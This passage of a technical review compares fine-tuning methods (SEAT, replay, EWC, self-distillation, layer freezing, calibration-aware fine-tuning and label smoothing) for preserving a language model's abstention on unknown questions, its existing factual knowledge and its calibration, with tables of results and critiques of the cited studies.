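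| Method | Replies judged as valid abstentions |
|---|---|
| SEAT | 95.4% |
| Replay | 80.6% |
| EWC | 1.6% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% |

Removing one component of SEAT at a time lowered its score to 63.0% and 80.6%, so both contributed.

Replay, which mixed in one abstention example for every new fact, came second. The judges' second criterion may explain some of the gap between replay and SEAT. SEAT keeps the model close to the original model's replies, which usually mention the subject of the question, while a replay set with generic abstentions would teach replies that fail that criterion.

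EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier behaviour. It adds to the loss a term proportional to

Σ *F*ᵢ × (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ⁰)²

where *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ⁰ is its value before the update, and *F*ᵢ estimates its importance from how strongly it affects the model's predictions on a sample of old data. Shen and colleagues used questions that the original model declined as the sample, which should have favoured abstention. The model lost it almost entirely anyway.

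The R-Tuning score doesn't show how well replacing answers with "I don't know" would have worked, though that version couldn't have taught the new facts. The baseline used R-Tuning's official code, which kept the correct answers in the training text. The original Llama had learned none of the PISTOL facts, so most of the training examples would have contained an answer followed by a statement of doubt. A model that learned this pattern would make up an address before expressing doubt, and the judges were told to fail replies that made something up.

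Two other details make SEAT's 95.4% hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues checked that the original model declined this kind of question but didn't report its score, so we can't treat 95.4% as the share of abstention that survived. The judges may also have been lenient. They accepted one reply that explained how companies usually choose a shipping method, without saying that the model didn't know who would choose it under the specific contract.

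The 2025 version adds evidence for both models from an automatic score, which measures how close each reply's meaning is to a list of the original model's abstentions. A full abstention scores about 0.65, and a score below 0.5 usually means the model answered. The table gives results for questions about invented concepts, such as the rules of an imaginary sport, and for questions from whichever dataset, PISTOL or TOFU, the model wasn't trained on.

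| Model and training data | Invented concepts: full fine-tuning | Invented concepts: sparse only | Invented concepts: SEAT | Other dataset: full fine-tuning | Other dataset: sparse only | Other dataset: SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PISTOL | 0.293 | 0.562 | 0.620 | 0.397 | 0.421 | 0.603 |
| Qwen, PISTOL | 0.466 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 0.294 | 0.622 |
| Llama, TOFU | 0.324 | 0.452 | 0.643 | 0.390 | 0.378 | 0.631 |
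| Qwen, TOFU | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.471 | 0.642 |

SEAT scored above 0.6 in every case, while freezing weights alone helped clearly only for Llama on invented concepts. The results on the other dataset matter most because they show that the protection extends beyond the kind of name used in the penalty. PISTOL's companies have names like Wnzatj SAS, while TOFU's authors have ordinary names. One question was when the invented author Jaime Vasquez recognised his inclination towards writing. The fully fine-tuned copy answered "16", the LoRA copy answered "1983", and the SEAT copy answered that it had no information about him.

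The penalty didn't work well without the frozen weights either. Combined with full fine-tuning, it raised Llama's score on invented concepts from 0.293 to 0.504 but lowered the score on the other dataset from 0.397 to 0.324. The 2025 version also reports a test of sparse training with a penalty on the original, unswapped questions. The test's three scores match those of sparse training alone to the third decimal place, so that run may not have included a penalty.

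Models trained with SEAT learned the new facts almost perfectly by its own measure, with 98.7% to 99.9% overlap between their words and the correct answers. But this measure uses the same questions the models were trained on. SEAT trains a model to answer for one name and decline for a similar one, so the model might also decline when a user misspells the company's name or leaves out "SAS". A trainer should test reworded questions about the new facts before relying on the overlap figure.

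### Self-distillation for facts the model already knows

Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments on factual forgetting used the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and short questions about four relations, such as a place's country or a book's language. The training set contained 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. They measured forgetting on HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

With ordinary SFT, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at about 93% within two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. Half of the training set was known facts, and the model still answered 99% of those correctly. Mixing in known facts, a form of replay, therefore protected those facts but not others like them. Replay may suit abstention better because abstaining is a single behaviour that a few hundred examples can demonstrate, while each fact needs its own example.

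Self-distillation reduced the fall from 15 percentage points to about 2. It has two stages. The trainer first fine-tunes the model for one epoch on known facts only, which teaches it the question format, and freezes a copy of the result as the "teacher". The model then trains on all the facts, old and new, with the loss

loss = *L* + λ × τ² × *D*

where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* is the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the model's, averaged over the tokens of the training text. Both sets of probabilities are calculated after dividing the output scores by a temperature τ. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

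Unlike SEAT, self-distillation applies the penalty to the new facts themselves, yet the model still learns them. Suppose the training data places the invented city Bergadena in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy 60%, Greece 10% and all other countries combined 30%. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece towards 100%. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives Greece 55%, Italy 30% and the others 15%, which is the average of the teacher's probabilities and a target of 100% Greece. The model's top answer is now Greece, but it still ranks the other countries as the teacher did. At τ = 0.5 the result is similar, with somewhat more probability on Greece.

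This calculation suggests that the model's probability for a new fact may stay well below 100% even after long training, so a system that withholds low-confidence answers could withhold facts the model has just learned. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure this side effect.

When Kaplan and colleagues used the original model as the teacher instead of the lightly tuned copy, the model being trained learned new facts much more slowly and had the lowest accuracy on held-out facts. The original model hadn't learned the question format, so the penalty probably opposed learning the format too. Copies frozen after more than one epoch protected old facts less well. SEAT can use the original model as its reference because it applies the penalty only where the response shouldn't change.

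Raising the penalty strength λ to 1.5 reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more epochs to learn the new facts. With λ at 0.1 or 0.5, it learned faster but forgot more.

The results held for larger models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell to about 85% on held-out facts with ordinary SFT and stayed at about 95% with self-distillation. The benefit was larger for MaybeKnown facts. Llama's accuracy on these fell from about 63% to 45% with ordinary SFT, and Qwen's from 68% to 49%, but both were between 62% and 65% with self-distillation. Testing only the best-known facts therefore understates both the accuracy lost with ordinary SFT and the benefit of self-distillation.

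### Penalising weights instead of outputs

Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with several methods that restrict the weights. Weight decay shrinks all weights towards zero during training, while an L2 penalty penalizes every weight equally for moving away from its earlier value. EWC scales that penalty by each weight's importance, which the researchers estimated from known facts because they had no access to the pretraining data. The table gives each method's result at its best setting for the 1.5-billion-weight model.

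| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

None of the weight-based methods recovered more than about 5 of the 15 points. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

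EWC also failed to preserve abstention in Shen and colleagues' experiment, as did LoRA in the Jaime Vasquez example. Two groups studying different losses therefore found that keeping the weight changes small or simple gave little protection, while penalising changes in the model's outputs gave much more. SEAT's frozen weights are a partial exception, but they worked well only when combined with the output penalty.

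The output penalty doesn't need to cover the whole vocabulary. In a separate test with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues applied it to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. Forgetting was about 3 points, compared with about 10 for both ordinary SFT and a penalty on 76 random tokens. A trainer could therefore run the teacher over the training text once and store a short list of probabilities for each position, instead of keeping a second model in memory.

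### Freezing the layers that store new facts

Each layer of these models contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Earlier research links feed-forward blocks with stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one type of block at a time while keeping the other frozen.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
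|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only attention prevented nearly all the forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward block gave results in between. With one part, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and held-out accuracy was 91.8%. With another, it learned 24.2% and held-out accuracy was 88.3%. Forgetting seems to depend on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained.

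Freezing is therefore an alternative to filtering when the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, and it requires no sorting. But on the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one of its weight matrices in each layer. A trainer who freezes layers in a larger model should check that the model isn't learning the new facts.

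### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data doesn't consist of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, using the same self-distillation settings as before. To measure forgetting, they wrote questions about facts that appear in Alpaca and kept 229 that the original model reliably answered under SLiCK. They measured response quality on 200 instructions with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each response with a reference response, and counted ties as half a win.

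| Method | AlpacaEval wins | Accuracy on known facts | Change from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

The paper emphasises that accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest in any run, 86.9%, with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. Compared with the original model, ordinary SFT answered only about 6 fewer of the 229 questions correctly. Self-distillation answered about 13 more correctly than ordinary SFT, an encouraging but small difference for a single run. The difference between the two methods' AlpacaEval scores is within the 1 to 2 points by which scores varied when the same model was retested. The experiment shows that self-distillation can work on raw instruction data without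 an obvious loss of quality, but it gives only a rough idea of the benefit.

### Why similar names cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues attribute factual forgetting to interference between similar names. Their main evidence is that city-like names caused far more forgetting than random identifiers.

They then varied the similarity in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers, and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type. They measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between the original model's activations for the invented names and for real cities.

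| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose with similarity, which was already present before fine-tuning. The type of country name used as the answer made little difference. With a million facts, city-like names caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting and random place identifiers caused about 4, whether the countries paired with them were real, invented or random identifiers.

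Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the activations for held-out places moved during training. These activations moved by about 5% while the model learned the question format, whatever the names looked like. With city-like names and ordinary SFT, the movement grew to about 11%. It stayed near 5% with random identifiers and with city-like names under self-distillation.

A simple model of memory shows how this could happen. Represent each subject *x* by a vector *k*(*x*), called its key, and each answer *y* by a vector *u*(*y*). The network stores facts in a matrix *W* and gives answer *y* the score *u*(*y*) · *W* *k*(*x*). One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

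η × [*u*(*y*) · (*u*(*a*) − *ū*)] × [*k*(*j*) · *k*(*h*)]

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. If the keys don't overlap, Milan's scores stay the same.

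Over many new facts, these small changes partly cancel out, because the answers differ. According to the model, the typical size of what remains grows with

η × √(*M* × *r* / *d*)

where *M* is the number of new facts, *r* is their average squared overlap with the old subject, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The model forgets the old fact when this disturbance exceeds the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival. Facts with a small lead should be the most vulnerable, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

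The account would also explain why weight penalties have so little effect. They limit the size of an update regardless of which old subjects share a key with the new one, whereas a penalty on outputs directly limits changes in the scores of competing answers such as Greece and Italy.

Kaplan and colleagues present this as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, not as a way to predict how much. If the measured similarities are used as the overlaps, even the order is wrong. For a million random identifiers, *M* × *r* would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, it could be at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points of it and the names about 10. The measured similarity probably includes features common to almost any name, so the overlap that causes interference may be much smaller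 than 0.45 for identifiers.

Trainers can judge the risk to existing knowledge before they add new facts. Facts about new product codes are less likely to damage that knowledge than facts about new towns, people or medicines whose names resemble those the model already knows.

### Whether either method prevents the other loss

SEAT's results concern abstention and Kaplan and colleagues' concern factual forgetting. Neither paper fully tests its method on the other loss.

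Shen and colleagues come closer to testing whether a model forgets what it already knew. A model tuned with SEAT scored 0.991 on well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. After Llama was trained on PISTOL with SEAT, its TriviaQA score rose from 0.510 to 0.576, and its scores on eight of nine other standard tests changed by less than 0.015. SEAT therefore did no visible harm to general knowledge, but the comparison includes only the original model, not one with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show that SEAT prevented any forgetting. There may have been little forgetting to prevent, because PISTOL has only 400 facts, and names like Wnzatj SAS resemble Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers more than their city-like names. A forgetting test after training on TOFU's realistic author names would be more informative.

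Kaplan and colleagues didn't test abstention, and their recipe may not preserve it, because the teacher has already been trained for an epoch on questions that all come with answers. If the teacher stops abstaining during that epoch, the penalty will keep the model close to a teacher that always answers. Using the original chat model as the teacher would avoid this, but an untuned teacher worked worst in their experiments.

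The two losses also seem to have different causes. The PISTOL names should interfere little with real ones, yet full fine-tuning on them eliminated abstention. It also made the model invent an answer about Kevin Farrell, whose name looks nothing like the companies'. The behavioural account, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer, explains this more easily than interference does. Both papers link activation drift to the damage they measured, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because they tracked different kinds of question, and Shi and colleagues found that a model can stop abstaining while its activations still separate the questions it can't answer from those it can.

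One loss could combine SEAT's penalty on swapped names, which uses the original model as its reference, with self-distillation on known facts, which uses a lightly tuned teacher. Neither group tried this. The two penalties apply to different questions, so they need not conflict, but a trainer would have to tune their strengths together and measure both losses.

### What each method requires

The extra work differs considerably between methods.

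| Method | What it needs besides the new data | Extra computation | What the experiments show it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | The original model, and the subject's name marked in each question | A swapped copy of every example, plus the original model's predictions on it | Abstention |
| Replay of abstentions | Questions the original model declines, with suitable replies | One extra example per new fact, at the ratio tested | Abstention, somewhat less well |
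| Self-distillation | A lightly tuned copy, preferably trained on known facts | One preliminary epoch, plus the copy's predictions on every example | Known facts |
| Training attention only | Nothing | None | Known facts, but the model doesn't learn new ones |
| EWC | A sample of the old behaviour | A preliminary pass to estimate which weights matter | Very little of either |
| LoRA | Nothing | None | Known facts slightly, abstention hardly at all |

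SEAT suits a chat model that already abstains well and has to learn facts about identifiable people, companies or products. Finding the subject is easy when the questions follow a template, but harder when the new facts are spread through long documents. Neither version of the method was tested on documents like these.

Replay is the most practical choice when the trainer can supply examples but can't change the loss, as with many hosted fine-tuning services. The trainer can write the replay questions by swapping names as SEAT does, then use the original model's replies as the targets. This would keep the replies specific to each question. The trainer needs the original model only before training starts. Nobody has compared this method with SEAT directly.

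Self-distillation is the better-supported choice when preserving the model's existing knowledge matters most, especially if the new names resemble familiar ones. A trainer who uses it on a chat model should test whether the teacher abstains when it should before the second stage. If the teacher already invents delivery addresses, the trainer could try adding abstentions to the first epoch.

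## Training objectives that keep confidence calibrated

The methods in the previous section keep a model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy, so that it retains old facts or continues to abstain. Several other training objectives aim directly to make the model's probabilities match its accuracy after fine-tuning. However, studies disagree about whether ordinary fine-tuning damages calibration.

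### Why SFT can improve calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the SFT loss favours calibration, as the pretraining loss does. Suppose a model can't tell 100 yes-or-no questions apart, and the right answer is "yes" for 70 of them. If it gives "yes" a probability of *p* every time, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Now suppose the model trains by reinforcement learning instead, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes it towards answering "yes" with full confidence. A KL penalty can restrain this, but Xie and colleagues gave theirs a weight of only 0.001. DPO has a similar tendency, because its loss on a pair of responses keeps falling as the preferred one pulls further ahead.

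To test the argument, they fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same questions, one each with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning). On classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

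| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both the model's confidence levels and its ranking of answers by confidence. On TriviaQA, the original model was almost 100% confident in the top six tenths of its answers, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. After SFT, the tenth with 44% accuracy had an average confidence of 46%.

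Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but in their results both methods lowered ECE and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is always nearly certain becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can repair overconfidence but does not show that it preserves good calibration.

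The test also suited SFT because the model had practised the same judgement in training. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, and the training data included right and wrong answers to maths and trivia questions, each with the correct "Yes" or "No" verdict. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also finds that GRPO gives higher accuracy but also overconfidence, while SFT gives better calibration but smaller gains in accuracy. It proposes a calibration-aware form of reinforcement learning and reports that this removes the extreme overconfidence without hurting performance.

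### Where fine-tuning made confidence worse

Other studies found that instruction tuning made calibration worse. As described earlier, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Meta's instruction-tuned Llama was more overconfident than its base version. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compared several open models with their instruction-tuned versions on a multilingual knowledge test. Calibration was worse after tuning in every language, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

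Fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, with right answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. In one setting, standard SFT raised the score by 14.7 points, and the paper's method, FINCH, raised it by 9.1. The Brier score also rises when a model gets more answers wrong, so some of the increase may reflect lost accuracy.

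*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores on longer answers before and after SFT. It fine-tuned six models, the largest with 14 billion weights, on translation into Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school maths (GSM8K), and used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each score ranked the answers by quality. After SFT, the ratio fell in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and rose in the other 104. Of these changes, 43 falls and 47 rises were statistically significant.

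The even split is probably misleading. For BART on SQuAD, the ratio rose by 0.626 with token probability as the score and fell by 0.638 with token entropy. Both scores come from the same probabilities, and entropy is normally low when the top probability is high, so the two should improve together. The most likely explanation is that the study didn't reverse the sign of entropy to turn it from a measure of uncertainty into one of confidence. In that case, a fall in its ratio is an improvement. The same pattern appears in a separate test on TruthfulQA, where the original Qwen model's AUROC was 0.687 with token probability and 0.317 with token entropy. These add up to almost exactly 1, as the AUROCs of a score and its reverse would.

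Token probability avoids this problem. Its ratio rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. It rose for all six models on SQuAD and for five of six on translation, but fell for four of six on maths. Even these results call for caution, because a base model's output before SFT is often not an attempt at the task. Between the first and last epochs of training, only two of the falls the study counted were significant.

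The ratio can still move sharply during training. Over 10 epochs, it shifted by up to 0.290 from one epoch to the next, partly because token probabilities tend to rise with training whether or not the answers improve. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose in 53% of the epoch-to-epoch changes, but quality rose with it in only 8%. If confidence rises more for some answers than for others, their ranking by confidence can change. On SQuAD and GSM8K, answers to questions that resembled the training data received slightly higher confidence. A trainer who picks a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) by accuracy should therefore check its confidence too.

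### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their confidence can change along the way. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned from a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each correct final answer. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

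They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. They tested whether confidence before the model started reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. They then sampled many solutions and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The table shows results averaged over four sets of maths problems.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
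|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Yet only its confidence over complete solutions clearly improved the vote. After distillation, the model's initial confidence was the most informative, but late in the reasoning its confidence became higher on wrong solutions than on right ones.

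A system can also use confidence during reasoning to abandon unpromising solutions early. Li and colleagues consider SFT the best method for this, but their results leave the ranking of methods uncertain. When they cut the token budget to 30% by stopping low-confidence solutions, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school maths competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with SFT and from 20.8% to 26.5% with distillation. On the larger MATH500 set, distillation gained more than SFT. The study doesn't report ECE, so its results show how well confidence separates good solutions from bad ones, but not whether confidence is too high.

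### What explains the disagreement

Much of the conflict between studies comes from their choice of starting model. Base models tend to be well calibrated, so instruction tuning has more room to harm their calibration than to improve it. Xie and colleagues instead started from an overconfident model, whose calibration had room to improve.

The SFT loss also rewards calibration on the text the model trains on. Instruction data is mostly full replies to requests, which gives the model little practice in assigning probabilities to the options of a knowledge test. Xie and colleagues tested on the same kinds of question they trained on, so their result doesn't mean that SFT on contracts or customer emails will keep a model calibrated on trivia.

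Long answers, such as maths solutions, complicate calibration further because most of their tokens are wording and intermediate steps. A model can assign high probability to each next word and still reach a wrong result. This may be why, after SFT on maths, token probability ranked answers less well for most of the smaller models, while SFT improved the ranking of maths answers when Xie and colleagues asked for a separate "Yes" or "No".

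The studies also used different measures, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Inflated confidence raises ECE but doesn't necessarily change AUROC or the rejection ratio.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied models that had become overconfident after preference training. They attribute the problem to preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer response *w* to response *l*. A model that reflected this would satisfy

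π(*w*) / (π(*w*) + π(*l*)) = 0.7

where π is the probability the model gives to a response. RLHF and DPO tend to push this ratio well above 0.7, often close to 1. According to Xiao and colleagues, the habit of favouring one response carries over to multiple-choice questions. The model puts almost all its probability on one of A, B, C and D, whether or not that option is correct.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning aims to restore calibration in the finished model, without changing the preference training, because users often have access only to the final version. It is based on a theory of when a trainer can do this without losing accuracy.

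### When accuracy and calibration conflict

A model can have zero ECE and still have low accuracy, for example by assigning 25% to each of four options and being right 25% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the target model as the most accurate model with zero ECE. Here *a*\* is the target model's accuracy, and *a* is the accuracy of the model being trained.

They measure the distance between the two models as the target calibration error:

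TCE = average over questions of (1/*k*) × Σ |*p*\*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ|

where *k* is the number of options and *p*\*ⱼ and *p*ⱼ are the probabilities that the target and the trained model give to option *j*. A model's ECE can't exceed its TCE. (These bounds use class-wise ECE, which covers the probability of every option and not just the chosen one.) The theory then separates two regimes:

| Regime | Accuracy | Bounds |
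|---|---|---|
| Calibratable | *a* up to *a*\* | 0 ≤ ECE ≤ TCE ≤ 2(*a*\* − *a*) |
| Non-calibratable | *a* above *a*\* | 0 < ECE ≤ TCE ≤ 2(*a* − *a*\*) |

If *a*\* is 60%, models with 50% and 70% accuracy can both keep their ECE at or below 0.20, but only the 50% model can reach zero. TCE also has a lower bound of *C* × |*a*\* − *a*|, where *C* is an unknown constant between 0 and 1.

The proof of the upper bound shows only that some model with accuracy *a* satisfies it, and Xiao and colleagues accept that a badly trained model can lie above it. The division into regimes follows directly from defining *a*\* as the highest accuracy possible with zero ECE, since any more accurate model must then have some calibration error. Applying the theory to a real model requires knowing *a*\*, and the paper leaves open how to find it.

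### Adding calibration error to the loss

For the non-calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = *L* + λ × *E*

Here *L* is the ordinary SFT loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *E* is the average squared difference between the model's option probabilities and better-calibrated probabilities. Nobody knows the ideal probabilities for a single question, so the method estimates them from groups of questions, alternating between estimation and training.

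At the start of each round, the method sorts the training questions into 10 groups by the model's confidence in its top option and computes the model's accuracy on each group. Suppose the model answers 70% of the questions in the group with confidence above 90% correctly, and on one question in that group it gives A 95%, B 3%, and C and D 1% each. The target for A becomes the group's accuracy, 70%. A formula divides the other 30% among the remaining options while preserving their ranking, giving B about 10.6% and C and D about 9.7% each. The model then trains on both these targets and the correct answers.

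This is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when some of its quantities are unobserved. The usual guarantee of convergence doesn't cover the experiments, because it requires questions with two options, a different measure of error, and direct adjustment of the probabilities instead of a network's weights.

### What calibration-aware fine-tuning achieved

The experiments used four open chat models and 3,000 training questions from three multiple-choice collections, MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The simpler method, CFT, trains only on the letter of the correct answer. RCFT also trains on the text of the question and adds the calibration penalty with λ = 1. The table gives results on 2,000 other questions from the same collections.

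| Model | ECE: original | ECE: CFT | ECE: RCFT | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: CFT | Accuracy: RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT greatly reduced overconfidence in every model without lowering accuracy. Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, whose questions were not in the training data. Llama's ECE there fell from 0.121 to 0.069, and the other three models improved by more. General chat quality hardly changed, with AlpacaEval win rates within 1.3 points of the original models'.

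The size of the improvement depends on how the tester groups the answers. With 14 groups instead of 10, Llama's ECE after CFT was 0.044, nearly twice the 10-group figure but still far below the original model's 0.186.

Despite its name, CFT contains no calibration term. Xiao and colleagues found that adding the calibration penalty in this regime made little difference, so they report results without it. The improvement in calibration came from ordinary SFT on questions from the right subjects. In the main text, they attribute it to knowledge of the subjects, but in an appendix they say that the model learns patterns rather than knowledge. The small gains in accuracy fit the second explanation better, as does Xie and colleagues' argument that the SFT loss itself favours calibration.

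RCFT's higher accuracy is harder to interpret. Llama gained 21 points on questions from the training collections, but it scored 79.9% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 80.0% with CFT. Three thousand questions seem too few to teach a model that much general knowledge. The gain may have occurred because some test questions closely resemble training questions, whose full text RCFT learns. Anyone hoping to reproduce it should check for such overlap first.

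The penalty itself did little good even with RCFT, as Llama's results at different strengths show.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.154 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 83.4% |
| 1.8 | 0.018 | 43.7% |
| Penalty only | 0.0002 | 24.8% |

At the chosen penalty strength of 1, Llama was no better calibrated than without the penalty, and its accuracy was 6 points lower. OLMo 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. A weak penalty made calibration worse in all four models. When trained on the penalty alone, all four ended up close to 25% accuracy, because guessing evenly among the options is the easiest way to have no calibration error.

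Ordinary SFT on the answers to a few thousand multiple-choice questions from the relevant subjects can bring an overconfident model's confidence much closer to its accuracy. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older and simpler way to discourage overconfidence. In ordinary SFT, the training target gives the correct token a probability of 100%. Smoothing mixes this with an even distribution over all *K* possible tokens:

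smoothed target = (1 − β) × original target + β/*K*

With four options and β = 0.1, the correct option gets a target probability of 92.5% and each of the others gets 2.5%. A model that matches these targets is never more than 92.5% confident. In a language model, *K* is the size of the vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more, so each wrong token gets about a millionth of the probability.

Label smoothing softens the target equally for every question, so it can keep the model's confidence down overall but gives it no information about which answers to doubt.

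The evidence for label smoothing is mixed. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration deteriorated significantly after instruction tuning and that smoothing can maintain it. But in some settings smoothing lost most of its effect, which they link to the size of a model's vocabulary and internal activations. Smoothing also takes more memory than the ordinary loss, and they wrote a custom program to reduce its memory use.

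In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, label smoothing lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190, but lowered OLMo 2's from 0.156 to 0.101. It also reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2 to 7 points for three of the four models. The weak result on Llama is puzzling, since plain SFT with unsmoothed targets reduced ECE to 0.024. This is a good reason to compare smoothing with plain SFT on in-domain questions before adopting it.

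### Preserving what pretraining taught

Earlier work treated poor calibration as a form of forgetting. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) studied RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words and that developers mainly fine-tuned as a classifier. The pretrained model was fairly well calibrated at filling in words, with an ECE of 3 to 8 percentage points on seven text collections.

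They then fine-tuned the pretrained model to recognise whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Within three epochs, it was almost 100% confident even about Wikipedia passages, which weren't pairs of questions. Its activations for text from different sources had also become harder to tell apart. He and colleagues reasoned that a classifier that kept more of the pretrained model's features would be less confident about unfamiliar text.

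Their method trains the classifier while it continues to fill in masked words:

loss = *L* + α × *D* + β × ‖*h*‖

Here *L* is the classification loss, *D* is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions for masked words in general text, and ‖*h*‖ is the size of the model's internal representation of the input. The weights α and β set the strength of the last two terms. The table gives ECE in percentage points for three tasks, measured on data from a different source than the training data.

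| Method | Inference between sentences | Recognising paraphrases | Choosing the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
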